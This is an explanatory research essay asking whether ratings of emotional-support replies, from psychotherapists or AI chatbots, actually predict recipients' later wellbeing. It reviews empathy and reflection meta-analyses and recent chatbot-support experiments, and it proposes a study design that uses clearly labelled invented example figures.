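To find out whether highly rated support leaves people better off, researchers have to follow up with the people who received it, as psychotherapy researchers have done for decades. Psychotherapy studies usually use ratings of therapists rather than of written replies, but their results suggest how strong a link to expect between ratings and benefit.

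### Empathy ratings and the results of therapy

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 82 samples with 6,138 clients. Ratings of a therapist's empathy had a correlation of 0.28 with client outcomes (plausible range 0.23 to 0.33) and accounted for about 8% of the variance in them. If both measures are normally distributed, about 59% of clients whose therapists scored above average for empathy would do better than average, compared with 41% of other clients.

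*Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the review, gives separate figures for each type of rater. It covers 59 samples and 3,599 clients, with an overall correlation of 0.31.

| Source of the empathy score | Number of results | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 38 | 0.32 |
| Outside observer | 27 | 0.25 |
| Therapist | 11 | 0.20 |
| Empathic accuracy | 5 | 0.08 |

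The observers' 0.25 is the most encouraging figure for anyone who relies on third-party raters. Their scores predicted outcomes nearly as well as the clients' own, and the difference was not statistically significant, even though on some widely used scales the trained observers listened to only two to five minutes of a recorded session.

The low figure for empathic accuracy is weak evidence about whether it helps to read someone's feelings from moment to moment. It is based on only five results, and the studies typically measured accuracy by having therapists fill in a personality scale or symptom list as they thought the client would.

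None of these correlations shows that empathy caused the improvement. Clients who are getting better may think more kindly of their therapist, and friendly, talkative clients may be easier to empathise with. Some of the outcome measures were also close to ratings of the therapist. Elliott and colleagues counted client satisfaction as an outcome in 2011, and the link was slightly stronger for such broad measures. Observers' scores are less affected because the client doesn't supply both numbers, although a client who is doing well can still make a session sound better.

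The ratings also cover much more than a single reply, since clients in the 2018 review had 25 sessions on average, according to Mad in America, a website that covers mental health. A client who has spent months with a therapist has far more evidence to base a rating on than someone who has read three sentences from a chatbot. So 0.28 is probably near the best a developer could hope for from ratings of single replies.

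Ratings of a single meeting can be linked to how people feel afterwards. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients and clinicians both scored the empathy the clinician had shown. The patients' scores averaged 85 out of 100 and the clinicians' averaged 62, with a correlation of only 0.12 between them. The patients' scores were linked to their emotional wellbeing and, less certainly, to the change in their anxiety. The clinicians' scores were not linked to anxiety or to patients' satisfaction, but the clinicians were judging themselves, which may be harder than judging a colleague.

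Flückiger (2018) reports on more than 300 studies of a related measure, the therapeutic alliance (how well client and therapist work together). A better alliance was associated with better outcomes no matter who rated it, and this was also true in therapy over the internet.

### Why counting empathic behaviour is not enough

In many rating schemes for chatbots, raters check whether a reply contains a particular behaviour, such as an empathic reflection, which restates what the person said. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) combined 43 samples, totalling 2,710 therapy clients, to test whether reflections were associated with better results. The average correlation was 0.02. For outcomes at the end of therapy it was 0.03, with a plausible range of −0.06 to 0.13. Complex reflections, in which the therapist guesses at something the client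 has only implied, did no better than simple ones.

Observers can identify reflections reliably, so poor agreement between raters doesn't explain why counts of reflections predicted almost nothing. One reason is that a count treats good and bad reflections alike. Elliott and colleagues describe two remarks by a therapist to a client, Paula, that would each count as one reflection. In one session, the therapist summed up her wish to stand up for herself without driving people away, and Paula agreed as the therapist spoke. In another, the therapist guessed wrongly at the source of her feelings of failure, and Paula sighed, fell silent for almost nine seconds and then said no.

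The questioning reply in the invented case opens by mentioning the woman's three nights without sleep. She might answer "Exactly" or "It's not about the sleep." A rater who sees only one message and one reply doesn't see her answer, which is the kind of evidence that distinguished Paula's two sessions.

Reflections may still help clients despite the near-zero correlation. Therapists may use more of them when a client is struggling, which could hide a benefit. When a study reported only that a result was not significant, the researchers entered it as zero, which also pulls the average toward zero. And much of the evidence comes from motivational interviewing for substance misuse, which is very different from comforting someone after a family argument.

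A newer study helps explain how a behaviour can be a sign of good support without being the cause. *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome* (Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) used software to rate 845,953 statements by 48 therapists at a university counselling centre, then compared the ratings with changes in the symptoms of 610 clients. Clients improved more with therapists who generally used more reflections and open questions. But among clients of the same therapist, those who received more reflections and open questions did not improve more than the others. The software's empathy scores were not significantly linked to improvement.

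Developers face the same two comparisons when they count behaviours in chatbots' replies. A count might help them pick the better of two models, if good models happen to reflect more, but still be useless for picking the better of two replies from one model. Training a model to raise its count would then be a mistake, because the model would learn to produce the counted behaviour without learning whatever made the support good.

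More empathy may also be the wrong aim in some cases. *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science* (Nook and Zaki, 2026) discusses exposure therapy, in which people with anxiety gradually face what they fear. A therapist who shares too much of the client's anxiety may offer constant reassurance, which can confirm the client's belief that they can't cope. The paper cites studies in which therapists who described themselves as more empathic carried out exposure therapy less well. Those studies looked at how therapists worked, not how clients fared, but they give a reason to doubt that the most comforting reply is always the most helpful.

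### Changes after one message or conversation

The quickest way to test a chatbot's effect is to ask people how they feel straight after reading its reply. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) announced five experiments that did this. Antipov (2026) describes their method in *Даже ваш лучший друг проигрывает ИИ*, a Russian news report. The 1,233 participants imagined everyday troubles, such as missing out on a promotion, and read messages from either ordinary people or one of three models (ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded). Nobody told them who had written each message.

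For anger and fear, the models' messages seemed more supportive and left people calmer than the human ones. For sadness there was no clear difference. Adding or removing sentences that validated the person's feelings hardly changed how helpful people found the messages. Specific steps a person could take immediately, such as a breathing exercise, mattered most, whether a model or a person suggested them. Human writers more often suggested a walk or a cup of tea.

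These experiments collected ratings and reported feelings from the same people, so they come closer than most to testing whether ratings predict benefit. But the participants only imagined being angry or afraid, and they answered both kinds of question within minutes. Someone who likes a message will probably also report feeling calmer. A breathing exercise may also help more with imagined anger than with anger from a real quarrel with a sister.

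Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, had 279 people vent to an AI, which one group believed was a human. Stress and loneliness fell and perceived support rose in both groups, which benefited about equally. Since everyone received replies, the improvement could have come from putting the problem into words rather than from the replies.

It is tempting to conclude from such results that people felt better because they felt supported. Averages can't show this. In the invented figures below, four people rate a reply and researchers record how far their stress falls:

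| | Rating of the reply | Fall in stress, first case | Fall in stress, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Person 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Two groups can have the same average rating and the same average change, even when ratings predict benefit perfectly in one group and predict the opposite in the other. To tell the groups apart, researchers have to compare each person's rating with that person's change.

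Ratings of real conversations also depend on whether people got the kind of partner they wanted. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. They then assigned partners at random, so many people got the kind they had not chosen. Participants talked by text for five minutes and knew which kind of partner they had. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

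The final analysis covered 944 people, 529 with an AI and 415 with a human. Participants rated the AI's support as better than the human's only if they had chosen an AI. A developer who collects ratings from willing users may therefore overestimate how highly the same replies would be rated by someone who turned to the chatbot only because no person was available.

Exclusions may have affected this comparison. Shi and colleagues left out conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages, along with some others. By a rough calculation, this removed about 11% of the people assigned to an AI and 22% of those assigned to share an experience with a human. If many of the excluded human conversations failed because the listener barely replied, the remaining ones make human support look better than it was.

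The experiments did not measure whether anyone's problems got better. They found that talking with an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had originally asked for a human. So a chatbot can gain users without being rated higher than a person.

### Changes over weeks

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a much longer trial, in which 981 people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Weekly surveys covered loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

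Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial can compare ways of using it but can't show whether people would have been better off without it. Shi and colleagues found in the trial's data that, among people assigned to personal conversations, the preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for seeking it from AI rose by 11.6%. Conversations on other subjects did not produce this shift.

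Whether confiding in a chatbot helps or harms someone depends on what it replaces. Someone who used to keep everything to themselves may gain from it, while someone who stops calling a close friend may lose a lot. In the second case, high ratings could be a warning sign, because people are likely to return to a chatbot they find very supportive.

The trial produced more than 300,000 messages. According to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, software scored the conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or using pet names. These scores describe how attached a user seems to be. They don't measure whether a reply was supportive, so they can't replace ratings from recipients, lay raters or clinicians.

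A newer trial suggests that supportive replies may not be enough to reduce loneliness. In *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, Petrova (2026) reports that people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day became less lonely over time, and that this worked better than talking to a highly supportive chatbot. A peer also offers company, which a chatbot's wording cannot replace. Antipov makes a similar point about advice, noting that a friend can come along on the walk a chatbot recommends.

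The result might differ for another outcome. A chatbot could calm someone down without making them less lonely, and a study that measured only loneliness would miss that benefit. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance what a reply is supposed to improve.

| Study | Length | Outcome | What people or software scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Manchester | One message | Feelings after reading | Readers scored the message |
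| Hu | One session | Stress and loneliness | Participants reported perceived support |
| Shi and colleagues' experiments | Five minutes | Later choice of partner | Participants scored the conversation |
| OpenAI and MIT | Four weeks | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | Software scored signs of emotional involvement |

The first three studies collected ratings from recipients or readers but measured outcomes almost immediately. The fourth followed people long enough to see a lasting change but relied on a different kind of score. None of the four was designed to test whether a third-party rater's score for a reply predicts how its recipient is doing weeks later, and for chatbots that link remains an assumption.

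### Why the link is hard to measure

The rating and the outcome usually come from the same person. Some people answer every question cheerfully, and this alone can create a correlation. If this habit accounted for a fifth of the variance in both ratings and reported wellbeing, the two would have a correlation of 0.20 even if the replies did nothing, not far below the 0.28 from psychotherapy.

People also tend to recover without help. The woman who missed the lunch wrote her message after three nights awake and an afternoon in tears. She will probably feel better after a night's sleep, whichever reply she gets, but researchers without a comparison group would credit the chatbot. Recovery without help could also distort the link between ratings and benefit, because people with smaller problems may both recover faster and like a reply more easily.

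A single reply is a very small part of someone's month. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial exchanged more than 300 messages each, on average, and events in the rest of their lives presumably affected them too. If the true effect of a reply is small, researchers need many participants to detect it. The figures below are the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual level of statistical significance.

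| True correlation between rating and outcome | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.28 | About 100 |
| 0.10 | About 780 |
| 0.05 | About 3,140 |

Rating a week of conversation may be more realistic than rating one reply. The ratings would have a better chance of predicting benefit, but raters would have far more to read.

Trials usually test a whole system. A 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built to deliver therapy, compared its users with people on a waiting list. This is a good way to find out whether a chatbot helps overall, but any improvement could come from particular replies, the habit of writing every day or the feeling of being in treatment. Two chatbots could help equally in a trial even if raters greatly preferred the replies of one.

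The system can also change during the study. If a company updates its model in the second week, participants no longer receive the kind of replies they rated at the start. Researchers can prevent this by using the same version throughout, but that version may be out of date when the results appear, as several of the models above already are.

Dropout is another problem. People who dislike a chatbot may stop using it and stop answering surveys, which removes many of the low ratings and perhaps many of the bad outcomes. The people who remain then look both satisfied and well. Researchers should keep surveying people who have stopped using the chatbot and report how many left each group.

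### A study that could test the link

A better study would recruit people who want to discuss a problem of their own and are not in immediate danger. Before writing anything, they would report their wellbeing and say whether they would prefer a human or an AI, since Shi and colleagues found that this preference affects ratings. They would also score a few standard replies to someone else, to show how generously they rate in general.

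Each person would then talk to a chatbot over a week and score its replies. Lay raters and clinicians would score a sample of the same replies without knowing how the person fared. The researchers would measure wellbeing again the next day, after a week and after a month. They would also ask about specific events, such as whether the person had slept or spoken to their sister, because cheerfulness distorts these answers less than answers about mood.

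The simplest analysis fits this equation separately for each kind of rater:

later wellbeing = b₀ + b₁ × earlier wellbeing + b₂ × rating + error

Here b₂ is the difference in later wellbeing associated with one extra rating point, among people with the same initial wellbeing. If b₂ is clearly above zero for clinicians and near zero for lay raters, the clinicians' ratings predict benefit better. This still wouldn't show that better replies caused the difference, because someone who was about to recover anyway might get on better with the chatbot.

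Researchers could write instructions for 20 versions of the chatbot that differ in how much they soothe, question, take sides or give practical advice, and randomly assign 200 people to each. This would spread generous raters and people with minor problems about evenly across the versions. The researchers would then check whether the versions with the highest average ratings also produced the best average wellbeing. Another group would write about their problem but receive no reply until later, to show how much people improve without a reply.

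The results might look like these invented figures for three of the versions, with wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Version | Recipients' rating (1–5) | Wellbeing next day | Wellbeing after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the person's side | 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Asks questions | 4.1 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Suggests practical help | 3.9 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| No reply | – | 5.7 | 5.9 |

In this example, recipients' ratings rank the three versions correctly for the next day but in reverse order for the following month. The ratings would be valid as a measure of short-term comfort, but a developer who used them to choose a chatbot for long-term benefit would pick the worst one. Clinicians' or lay raters' scores may or may not match the last column better, so the study would compare the scores from all three groups of raters.

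Even 4,000 people would give a fairly blunt answer. With 20 versions, the correlation between average rating and average wellbeing would have to be at least 0.44 to be statistically significant. Differences between versions are also likely to be small. If the versions' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, where 1 is the standard deviation of individual people's wellbeing after adjustment for their starting point, the reliability of the averages would be:

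0.1² / (0.1² + 1/200) = 0.67

Even perfect ratings would then have an expected correlation of only about 0.82 with the measured averages. The study could detect a strong link between ratings and benefit but could easily miss a moderate one.

Researchers could start more cheaply with data from finished trials. The OpenAI and MIT trial has conversations from 981 people and weekly surveys of how they were doing. If participants' consent and privacy allowed it, lay raters and clinicians could score some of the model's replies to each person from the first week. Researchers could then test whether those scores predict loneliness in the fourth week, after adjusting for loneliness at the start. The sample is large enough to detect a correlation of 0.10. A correlation would not prove cause, and many of the conversations were not about anything upsetting, but a result near zero for the personal conversations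 would be a reason to doubt the ratings before anyone paid for a larger trial.
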